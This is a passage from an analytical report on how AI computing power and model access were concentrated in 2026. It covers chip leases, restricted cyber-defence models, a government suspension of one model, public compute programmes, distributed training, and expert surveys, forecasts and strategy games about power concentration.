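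On those terms, SpaceX had the stronger position. It could take back the chips within months, while a large new data centre can take years to build. It also had at least one other customer, the developer Reflection AI, which agreed in June to pay $150 million a month through 2029 (Constantin, *SpaceX Reflection AI deal*, 2026).

By October the two companies depended on each other much more. Anthropic had committed up to $120.5 billion. Once SpaceX delivers all the capacity, which Anthropic expected in December, Anthropic will pay about $3.1 billion a month, about two and a half times the monthly rate in the June terms. Neither company can give notice on the first of their two agreements until January 2027, or on the second until March, so Anthropic can count on the chips until at least April.

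Losing Anthropic would also hurt SpaceX's revenue. An unnamed customer, which Bloomberg identified as Anthropic, accounted for 34.5 percent of that revenue in the third quarter. Reflection AI's payments would replace only about 5 percent of the $3.1 billion lost. The published terms show that SpaceX could eventually withdraw the chips, but not that it has ever threatened to do so.

Anthropic has reduced the risk by using several suppliers. Its commitments include $114.5 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to IBTimes UK's *Anthropic Files for IPO at up to $2 Trillion Valuation*. The SpaceX commitment is the largest of the four and the first to end. Having four suppliers makes it unlikely that any one of them could shut Anthropic down, but all four compete with it. Google and Amazon also own shares in Anthropic, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s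 IPO filing opens the books*, so they have a reason to want it to succeed.

### The price for everyone else

The price of renting an AI chip for an hour rose by about 30 percent in the first months of 2026. Epoch AI considers OpenAI and Anthropic the most likely causes, because both were buying computing power so quickly. A university that could previously afford 100,000 chip-hours could afford only about 77,000 at the higher price. It lost almost a quarter of its compute because richer customers wanted more, even though no provider refused to serve it.

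It is unclear whether the Colossus lease itself contributed to this increase. Without it, Anthropic would probably have bid for more chips elsewhere, and the lease put a poorly used site to work. The June terms covered about 325,000 chips, so the full monthly fee implies a price of

$1.25 billion ÷ (325,000 chips × 730 hours) ≈ $5.27 per chip-hour

Epoch AI suggests that Anthropic may have paid a large premium. That would make sense for a company that needed hundreds of thousands of working chips at once, and few other buyers could have afforded it.

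### Models for selected users

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026 but said it would not offer the model to the public, so being able to pay was not enough to get access. It said Mythos could find and exploit software flaws better than all but the most skilled people. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) names 11 outside launch partners, including Apple, Google, Microsoft, the bank JPMorganChase and the Linux Foundation. More than 40 other organisations that build or maintain critical software also got access. Anthropic offered them up to $100 million in free usage, after which the model would cost $25 per million tokens read and $125 per million tokens written.

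Anthropic limited access because the same skill can repair software or attack it, and because it expected other developers to have similar models soon. It used its lead to give defenders a head start, much as Pilz and colleagues recommend. The first 50 or so partners found more than 10,000 serious flaws within about two months, according to Anthropic's *Expanding Project Glasswing* (2026). People without access also benefit when partners repair widely used software. For example, Mythos found a 27-year-old flaw in OpenBSD, an operating system that runs many firewalls, and OpenBSD's maintainers have fixed it.

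In June, Anthropic invited about 150 more organisations from over 15 countries, many of them in power, water, healthcare and communications. It chose organisations whose software could cause a catastrophe if successfully attacked. For most of them, it estimated that a major attack could affect more than 100 million people. This is a sensible way to do the most good with few places, but it favours big organisations, and a small hospital depends on its suppliers being included. Anthropic thought that hundreds of thousands of organisations, researchers and maintainers would probably need such tools, so the 200 or so partners were at most about one in a thousand of those who might need them.

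European governments were among those left out. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos is a wake-up call for Europe's AI safety apparatus* reports that the news site Politico spoke to officials from eight national cybersecurity agencies in April, and that only Germany's had opened talks with Anthropic about the model. Even the German agency could not test it, although Britain's AI Security Institute already had. Yoshua Bengio, a leading AI researcher, told Politico that he was deeply concerned that companies rather than regulators were deciding how to handle these risks.

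Politics may also have affected who got access. Semafor's *Japan, EU seek out AI models for cyber defense* reports that three Japanese banks received Mythos after the American treasury secretary met Japan's prime minister. The timing suggests a connection, though large banks might have qualified anyway. European institutions had other options, since OpenAI offered the European Union its latest model and the French developer Mistral was reportedly discussing a similar product with banks.

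An agency that tests one model may not get access to the next. Anthropic proposed access for the EU's cybersecurity agency, ENISA, in late May, but ENISA could not start testing Mythos 5 until around September. By then Anthropic had a newer version, Mythos 5.1, which ENISA could not use. According to Business Standard's *Anthropic gives EU access to Mythos months after model's release* (2026), a person familiar with the matter told Bloomberg that the British institute had not received the new version either.

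Google restricted its Gemini 4 Carbon model for a much shorter time. On 28 October it gave the model to some organisations in its Fairwind Program, according to Khaleej Times' *Google launches Gemini 4 Carbon AI model with cybersecurity focus* (2026). NDTV Profit's *Google Unveils Fairwind Programme With Gemini 3.8 Flash Cyber* reports that Fairwind has more than 650 partners, mainly government agencies, operators of critical infrastructure and major technology platforms. Only the partners' internal security teams may use the models. Google DeepMind's *Fairwind Program* gives the same reason for restricting access as Anthropic did, which is that defenders should be able to prepare before attackers have similar tools.

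About two weeks later, Google opened Carbon to paying developers and subscribers on its most expensive consumer plan. Free Press Journal's *Google Brings Gemini 4 Carbon To AI Mode In Search* gives the price as $2 per million tokens read and $10 per million written, less than a twelfth of Mythos Preview's price. Free users still had no access, so price had replaced selection as the main barrier.

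Two weeks may be too short to help defenders much. Anthropic's partners found flaws faster than they could check them, report them and install repairs. A longer restriction gives defenders more time but also leaves everyone outside the programme without the tool for longer. In October, Anthropic widened access somewhat by letting qualified security professionals apply for one of three levels of access to its strongest models.

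### Nineteen days without Fable 5

On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of one model: Mythos 5 for selected cyber defenders, and Fable 5, with much stronger safeguards, for everyone. Three days later, the American government ordered the company to stop all foreign nationals from using either version, including Anthropic's own foreign employees. Anthropic had no reliable way to check users' nationality immediately, so it switched off both versions for all customers, including Americans.

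The US government ordered Anthropic to suspend access to Fable 5 after learning that Amazon researchers had found a way around some of its safeguards. Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) argues that the method revealed only minor flaws that other public models could also find. Anthropic had a commercial interest in that conclusion. National Law Review's *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5* calls the order the first known American use of export controls on a particular frontier model.

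American organisations got access back first. On 26 June the government approved Mythos 5 for a group of them, reportedly around 100, according to Engadget's *US government allows Anthropic to redeploy its Mythos and Fable AI models* (2026). The government lifted the controls on 30 June, and Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day, according to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026). Foreign partners still had to wait for Mythos 5. Sobhan reported in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (2026) that the government had also asked OpenAI to limit GPT-5.6 to vetted partners.

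Most customers could manage for 19 days because Anthropic's older models still worked. A business that had built Fable 5 into its software had to switch models quickly or accept an interruption. The order cut off every Fable 5 user without changing who owned, rented or hosted any chips, so a country could have hosted the data centre running the model and still lost access to it.

Developers can refuse governments too. Anthropic would not allow unrestricted military use of its models, and the Trump administration designated the company a risk to the national security supply chain. Anthropic sued, and a federal judge in California ruled in its favour, but the dispute was still under appeal in October, according to IBTimes UK. A developer's refusal is one of the few practical checks on a government that wants to use AI in ways others oppose, but the case suggests that refusing can harm the developer's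 business.

### The warning to the British Parliament

A week after Fable 5 returned, researchers told British MPs that the United Kingdom could not rely on access to the most advanced AI. They estimated that the country hosts around 4 percent of the world's AI computing capacity but has sovereign control over only around 0.1 percent, according to Oxford Martin School's *Oxford researchers warn Parliament that the UK cannot rely on access* (2026). If those shares applied to the 20 million H100e sold by the end of 2025, Britain would host about 800,000 and control about 20,000.

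Foreign cloud companies run most of the British machines through a control plane, the software that starts servers and assigns work to them. Amro Awad, one of the researchers, said that if those companies or their governments restricted access, the servers could become unusable even though they were in Britain. The day after the briefing, a parliamentary committee warned that the country might not be able to rely even on its allies for technology.

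The researchers recommend sovereign control of the computing that critical national services need. They also want Britain to develop advanced models with countries such as Canada, France, Japan and South Korea, in a consortium like the physics laboratory CERN or the aircraft maker Airbus. The two proposals address different dangers. Domestically controlled chips would keep a hospital's software running if a foreign cloud company withdrew, but they would not have restored Fable 5, because Anthropic held the model's parameters. Running an open-weight model on those chips as a substitute would have cost less than a new consortium, but the model would have been weaker than Fable 5.

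### Publicly provided compute

Some governments subsidise computing power or give it away. By late 2025, the IndiaAI Mission had gathered about 38,000 AI chips, which Indian users could rent for around 65 rupees (roughly 75 US cents) an hour each. That is about a seventh of what Anthropic agreed to pay SpaceX per chip-hour, although the mix of chips differs. Private cloud companies own the chips, and the government pays part of the rent. The start-up Sarvam AI received 4,096 H100s through the scheme and presented models of 30 billion and 105 billion parameters in February 2026.

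The European Union had chosen 19 "AI factories" by October 2025. These centres combine public supercomputers with technical help, and start-ups and small companies can apply for free computing time. The largest machine in the network, JUPITER in Germany, has about 24,000 Nvidia chips of the H100's generation. Researchers have used Europe's public machines to train models such as EuroLLM-9B, which covers all 24 official EU languages. Its training used about 400 H100s in Barcelona.

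In the United States, the National Science Foundation began a pilot of the National AI Research Resource (NAIRR) in January 2024. The pilot gives researchers and teachers free access to government supercomputers and to services that companies donate, and by 2025 it had supported several hundred research projects. Nvidia and Microsoft together pledged contributions worth $50 million, the amount OpenAI spent on rented computing every 27 hours in 2025.

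| Programme | Price to the user | Scale compared with OpenAI at the end of 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| IndiaAI Mission | about $0.75 per chip-hour | 2.2% of its chips, counting each Indian chip as one H100 |
| EU AI factories | free for many users | 1.4% of its chips, counting only JUPITER |
| NAIRR pilot | free | Nvidia's and Microsoft's pledges equal 27 hours of its spending |

None of these programmes could match a frontier developer's computing power, but most academic work needs far less. The median foundation-model paper that Hao and colleagues studied used four chips, so 38,000 chips could support 9,500 such projects at once. Cheap public compute therefore helps people contribute to research much more than it helps a country compete at the frontier. It can also leave researchers dependent on companies, as in the NAIRR pilot, where companies donate some of the resources.

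French President Emmanuel Macron called for pooling compute in September 2026. India's chips and JUPITER together equal less than 4 percent of OpenAI's stock at the end of 2025, so pooling existing public machines would not be enough to catch up. Governments would have to buy many more chips or get the companies that own them to take part. They would also have to agree on whose projects run first, a problem that Paliskara and colleagues' agents handled badly even with a shared token budget.

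### Training over the internet

Small holders can also pool chips without a government or a common building. This used to be impractical for large models because the chips had to communicate constantly during training. In the usual method, each group of chips has a copy of the model and works on different text. After every step, the groups exchange the parameter changes they have calculated, so that all copies stay identical.

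If a model has 72 billion parameters and the change to each one is stored in two bytes, every exchange is 144 gigabytes. A fast home connection of one gigabit per second would take about 19 minutes to send it. If one training step takes ten seconds, the chips would be idle over 99 percent of the time.

In 2023, Google DeepMind researchers showed that separate groups of chips could instead take many steps before sharing only the combined result. This reduced communication about 500-fold without making the model worse. In the example, one exchange every 500 steps would add an average of only 2.3 seconds to each step. Developers can reduce communication further by compressing the messages, for example by rounding the numbers or sending only the largest changes.

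In March 2026, a project called Templar used such methods to train a 72-billion-parameter model over ordinary internet connections, according to an Observer opinion article by someone who works on distributed training. More than 70 independent contributors supplied hardware, and some joined or left during the run. The model scored close to Meta's Llama 2 70B on a standard set of tests. Another project trained an 8.6-billion-parameter model on consumer graphics cards from 330 contributors.

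Llama 2 was released in July 2023, so Templar's model was more than two and a half years behind even the open-weight models of its time. Distributed training removes the need for fast links between chips, but it does not reduce the number of operations needed to train a model. To match OpenAI's stock of computing power at the end of 2025, 70 contributors would each have to supply about 25,000 H100e. Such contributors would be large companies, not hobbyists, and they would need a reason to work together.

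Large companies can use the same idea to combine their own sites. In August 2025, Nvidia introduced networking equipment for linking distant data centres, because single sites were reaching limits on power and space. If distributed methods keep improving, a group of universities and a hyperscaler will both be able to train larger models, but the hyperscaler will still have more chips.

The methods may also make computing power harder to govern. Regulators can inspect a few huge data centres more easily than hundreds of small ones in different countries, and a training run can continue even if a contributor leaves or loses its chips. For now, the scarcity of chips limits what a group of contributors could train. Running a finished model takes far fewer chips, so it is much easier to spread out. Meta needed more than 16,000 chips to train its 405-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, but anyone with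 a single server of eight such chips can run it.

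## Expert surveys, scenarios and strategy games

No company or government has yet directed most of the world's AI, so researchers have explored what might happen by surveying experts, writing detailed scenarios and running games in which people act out a race to build advanced AI. Experts ranked concentrated power among the most severe AI risks, but none of 200 large companies acknowledged it in their public documents. In the best-documented game, several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time, and the side that fell behind often turned to military force.

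### The Delphi survey

In a Delphi survey, experts answer the same questions in several rounds. Between rounds, they read one another's anonymized answers and reasons and can change their own ratings. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-round Delphi survey of 272 experts from 37 countries, held between September and November 2025.

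One of the survey's 24 risks was "power centralization and unfair distribution of benefits". The definition covered both the concentration of power among those who control powerful AI and the inequality that results, so we cannot tell from a rating which of the two worried an expert more. Experts rated only risks they knew well, and 80 claimed expertise in this one. Each divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm, from negligible to catastrophic, according to how likely they thought each level was over the next five years.

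The average severity was 3.47 on a scale from 1 to 5, the fourth highest of the 24 risks. The three above it (dangerous AI capabilities, competitive races, and weapons and cyberattacks) all averaged 3.49, so the exact rank means little. On average, the experts gave an 18 percent chance of catastrophic harm, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 12 to 25 percent.

Another question went to all 272 experts, not just specialists in each risk, who might exaggerate the importance of their own subject. Each expert could pick up to three risks that concerned them most. Weapons and cyberattacks came first, chosen by 26.8 percent, and power centralization came second, chosen by 23.5 percent. If everyone had picked three risks at random, about 12.5 percent would have chosen each one.

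The 18 percent figure is easy to misread because "catastrophic" could mean either a global authoritarian lock-in or a financial loss of $100 billion, which is less than Anthropic has committed to pay SpaceX for computing power. One expert, rating a different risk, pointed out that a million software engineers each losing a year's pay of $100,000 would count as catastrophic even if society was flourishing. Some people who rated power centralization may have been imagining a dictatorship and others a market crash.

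The experts also rated each risk on the assumption that governments and companies make practical, cost-effective efforts to reduce it. The estimated chance of catastrophic harm from power centralization then fell to 11 percent, about three-fifths of its original level. For competitive races, it fell from 17 to 7 percent, about two-fifths of its original level. This suggests that the experts consider the risk from concentrated power harder to reduce, though each may have had different measures in mind.

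Saeri and colleagues report that experts disagreed most about the chance of extreme outcomes, and that power centralization was one of the more disputed risks, because there are no past cases to go by. The panel was also skewed, with 79 percent of its members from Europe or North America, and people who volunteer for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. In earlier forecasting research, specialists often gave extreme outcomes much higher probabilities than generalists with good forecasting records did.

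### The experts' reasons

Several experts described how an advantage in AI could spread. One expected established companies to use their control of computing power and distribution to squeeze out new laboratories. Another thought that AI companies with more money than they could usefully reinvest would buy land, housing and mines, raising prices for everyone else. A third imagined three companies selling their data to a government for surveillance.

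Experts could give the same rating while fearing very different harms. The expert who worried about new laboratories put the harm at between $100 million and $10 billion, roughly what investors would lose if promising start-ups had to close or sell cheaply. That harm is much smaller than the end of democracy, and competition law already deals with similar cases.

The published comments included very little argument against the concern that power will become concentrated. One expert conceded that data on AI's effect on productivity and jobs were inconclusive, and that the ten largest companies' 38 percent share of the S&P 500 stock index might be a bubble. Nobody in the published comments argued that rented chips, open-weight models or quick imitation could keep power spread out. The researchers chose comments partly for being representative, so the panel probably made few such arguments.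 The survey is therefore good evidence that many AI risk specialists worry about concentration, but a poor test of whether they are right.

### Silence in company reports

The same research group then checked whether large companies publicly acknowledge these risks. For *Unmitigated?* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues selected the world's 100 largest listed companies by market value and another 100 at random from the next 900. They collected 539 documents, mostly in January and February 2026, including an annual report from every company.

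A program searched the documents for 165 terms related to AI and its risks and found about 7,000 passages. A language model judged which of the 24 risks, if any, each passage acknowledged, and a person reviewed the evidence for every company and risk. To check the model, human coders judged whether each of 500 passages acknowledged any risk. The model generally agreed with the coders more often than they agreed with each other.

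Of the 100 largest companies, 41 acknowledged the risk of discrimination by AI. None of the 200 companies studied acknowledged the risk of power centralization. Among the 1,000 largest companies, the confidence interval for the share acknowledging that risk has an upper end of 2.7 percent, or 27 companies. This is partly because some companies acknowledged no AI risks, including 32 of the 100 largest.

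Company leaders may believe in the risk even if their annual reports don't mention it. These reports mainly warn investors about things that could hurt the company, so a company that gains from concentration has little reason to list concentration as a risk. Admitting the risk might also help a competition regulator build a case against the company. The coding rules also excluded shareholder proposals because they express someone else's position, not the company's.

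A company's silence in the sampled documents can be misleading. The researchers found no acknowledgement of this risk in Meta's documents, but in August 2026, months after they had collected them, Zuckerberg published a long manifesto against concentrated AI. The sample excluded OpenAI and Anthropic because neither was publicly listed, yet OpenAI has written about AI adding to the advantages of the largest institutions.

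### How the AI 2027 scenario uses compute shares

In April 2025 the AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, published *AI 2027*, a scenario in which a leading AI company automates its own research during 2027. How much research its AI systems can do depends on how much computing power the company has. Dean (2025), in *Compute Forecast*, worked this out by multiplying three estimates:

compute for a task = world stock × leader's share × fraction the leader spends on that task

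Dean expected the world's stock of AI compute to grow about tenfold from March 2025, to 100 million H100e at the end of 2027. He expected the leader's share to rise from about 5 percent at the end of 2024 to between 15 and 20 percent. Together, these changes would give the leader about 40 times as much compute.

Much of this concentration comes from companies and countries redirecting chips they already have. Dean assumed that Google would raise the share of its compute used for advanced general AI from about 30 to 90 percent. China's share of the world's compute would stay at around 13 percent, but almost all of it would go to a single national effort. A count of chips by owner or country would not show this change.

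The forecast also has the leader moving compute from customers to research.

| Use of the leader's compute | 2024 | Last quarter of 2027 |
|---|---|---|
| Training runs | 40% | 20% |
| Generating training data | 20% | 22% |
| Research experiments | 4% | 35% |
| Running AI researchers | 1% | 6% |
| Serving customers | 33% | 13% |
| Monitoring AI systems | 2% | 4% |

Customers would still get over 20 times as much compute as in 2024, because the total grows so quickly. The 6 percent for AI researchers would be enough to run about 600,000 copies at once, each producing 430 tokens a second.

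If the leader's share stayed at 5 percent instead of rising to 20, the leader would have 5 million H100e at the end of 2027 instead of 20 million, and could run only about 150,000 copies at the same speed. It would reach 20 million about 20 months later if the world's stock kept growing 2.25-fold a year. Even if the leader dropped its customers and used all their compute for experiments, it would have only about a third as much for experiments as in the original forecast.

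However, a large share of compute does not necessarily give a developer a large lead over its rivals. In Dean's illustration, OpenAI has 20 percent of the world's compute at the end of 2027 and Google's AI developers have 16 percent. If OpenAI were far ahead of Google at that point, most of the gap would have to come from better methods or an earlier start.

### The forecast compared with measured shares

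Dean's forecast for the end of 2025 was close to what Epoch AI later estimated.

| End of 2025 | Dean's forecast | Epoch AI's estimate |
|---|---|---|
| World stock | 18 million H100e | about 20 million |
| Leading developer's share | 9% | 9% of chips sold |
| Leading developer's compute | about 1.6 million H100e | 1.74 million |

Epoch AI's figures here are for OpenAI, which had a larger share of the chips already running (10 to 15 percent, Epoch AI estimates). The forecast did less well on individual owners. Dean expected Google's share to fall from 21 percent to 18 percent by the end of 2027, but Epoch AI put it at about 25 percent at the end of 2025.

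His estimates of how developers use their compute look weaker, and he calls them a best guess. For 2025, he put serving customers at 30 percent of the leader's compute and experiments at 5 percent. Epoch AI's breakdown of OpenAI's compute suggests much larger shares for both, though the categories may not match exactly. The difference matters because the forecast has compute for experiments growing about 500-fold between 2024 and late 2027. If experiments already took 30 percent of the leader's compute in 2024, reaching the same amount in late 2027 would mean only 70-fold growth.

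Dean's concentration forecast faces a harder test between April 2026 and March 2027, when he expected the leader's share to average about 14 percent. If the measured share is still around 9 percent, that forecast will have been wrong even if the world's stock grows as fast as he expected.

Europe 2031's *Compute Forecast* draws heavily on Dean's work to estimate how much compute each region will hold. It argues that foreign companies and governments would hesitate to cut off a continent that owned a meaningful share of the world's compute. Because the two forecasts share many assumptions, their agreement should not count as independent support.

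### The November 2026 revision

In August 2026, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that the AI Futures Project's forecasts had barely changed. Kokotajlo, who expected the fastest progress, gave even odds that a superhuman AI researcher would arrive before 2029. A superhuman AI researcher here means an AI that a company would rather depend on alone than depend on the world's best human researchers without AI.

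On 10 November, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that they all now thought it would probably arrive in 2027, unless developers deliberately slowed down a lot. They were responding to METR's estimate that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as it had historically, with AI causing perhaps 80 percent of the acceleration. They calculated that AI was speeding up research as much as it does five months later in the *AI 2027* scenario.

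Zvi Mowshowitz, in *Quickly, There's No Time*, agreed with the direction of the change but put the chance of such a system in 2027 at somewhat under 50 percent. He worried that some people were starting to treat superintelligence in 2027 as the expected outcome rather than a possibility.

The revision concerns speed, and the evidence for it came from one company, so it does not show that compute is becoming more concentrated. But it affects which distribution of compute matters. If AI takes over AI research in 2027, there will be little time before then to build new public data centres or break up large holdings, so the companies and governments that hold compute now will probably still hold most of it.

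### Forty-three games of Intelligence Rising

*Intelligence Rising* is a strategy game about a race to build AI powerful enough to transform society. Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues ran 43 games between September 2020 and July 2024 and describe them in *Strategic Insights from Simulation Gaming of AI Race Dynamics* (2024). Most games had 8 to 12 players, and at least 39 included people who worked in AI development or governance or were training to do so.

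In the standard design, two teams play governments, usually the United States and China, and two play technology companies. Each turn, a team chooses two policy actions and decides how to divide its AI research, without knowing what the others have chosen. It can keep either decision secret. A facilitator then works out the results and tracks each team's budget and its military, cyber and diplomatic strength. Each team has its own conditions for winning, but all four can lose together.

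The facilitators noticed several patterns:

- Teams tried to collect computing power, researchers and data.
- Spying was widespread, and teams very often stole models or secret methods.
- Companies usually sided with their own government.
- Several teams often reached the most advanced AI at about the same time.
- The side that was losing often used military force to stop the winner from deploying its AI.
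- Disruption to chip supplies, often because of a conflict over Taiwan, slowed AI without stopping it and made the world less stable.

Theft helps explain why having the most resources did not guarantee a lasting lead. The military attacks complicate the argument that a leader with a large advantage has room to be careful. In Armstrong and colleagues' model of a race, a team that falls behind can only cut corners on safety, but in the game it could also attack, so a bigger lead might make the leader less safe.

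The game is weak evidence of how likely any of this is. Gruetzemacher and colleagues describe outcomes with words such as "often" and "usually" instead of counting them, and facilitators had filled in a record for only 17 of the 43 games. The three facilitators helped design the game, decided the results of unusual moves, and wrote up the lessons. Players in five of the games came from conferences of the effective altruism movement, where AI risk is a common concern.

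Designers can also build concentration into a game from the start. Kokotajlo wrote in a comment on the AI Futures Project's blog that the project's war games usually have one leading company and a few close followers, because he expects small developers to struggle against giant data centres. Players can then explore what a leading company might do, but they cannot test whether one will emerge.

### What participants learned

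Some participants changed their minds. One expert in the Delphi survey revised their ratings for competitive races after reading other people's comments. The facilitators of *Intelligence Rising* became more worried about war between rival powers and more willing to accept China winning the race, provided that an agreement protected the independence of Western states.

These changes came from hearing arguments or watching invented events, so they are not new evidence about the world. The facilitators had often decided the outcomes that later persuaded them. The game is most useful for showing how familiar dangers might combine, for example when a government losing the race attacks before its rival can use its lead. Dean's forecast adds more to the debate about compute, because anyone can compare its numbers with later measurements.

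A strategy game could provide better evidence about unequal compute if its designers varied only the teams' starting shares. They could give all teams equal compute in half the games and one team a large lead in the others, assigning players at random. A facilitator who did not know the purpose of the comparison could decide the results. The designers could then count how often each version ended in war, theft or an agreement, though the counts would only show how people behave in a game.
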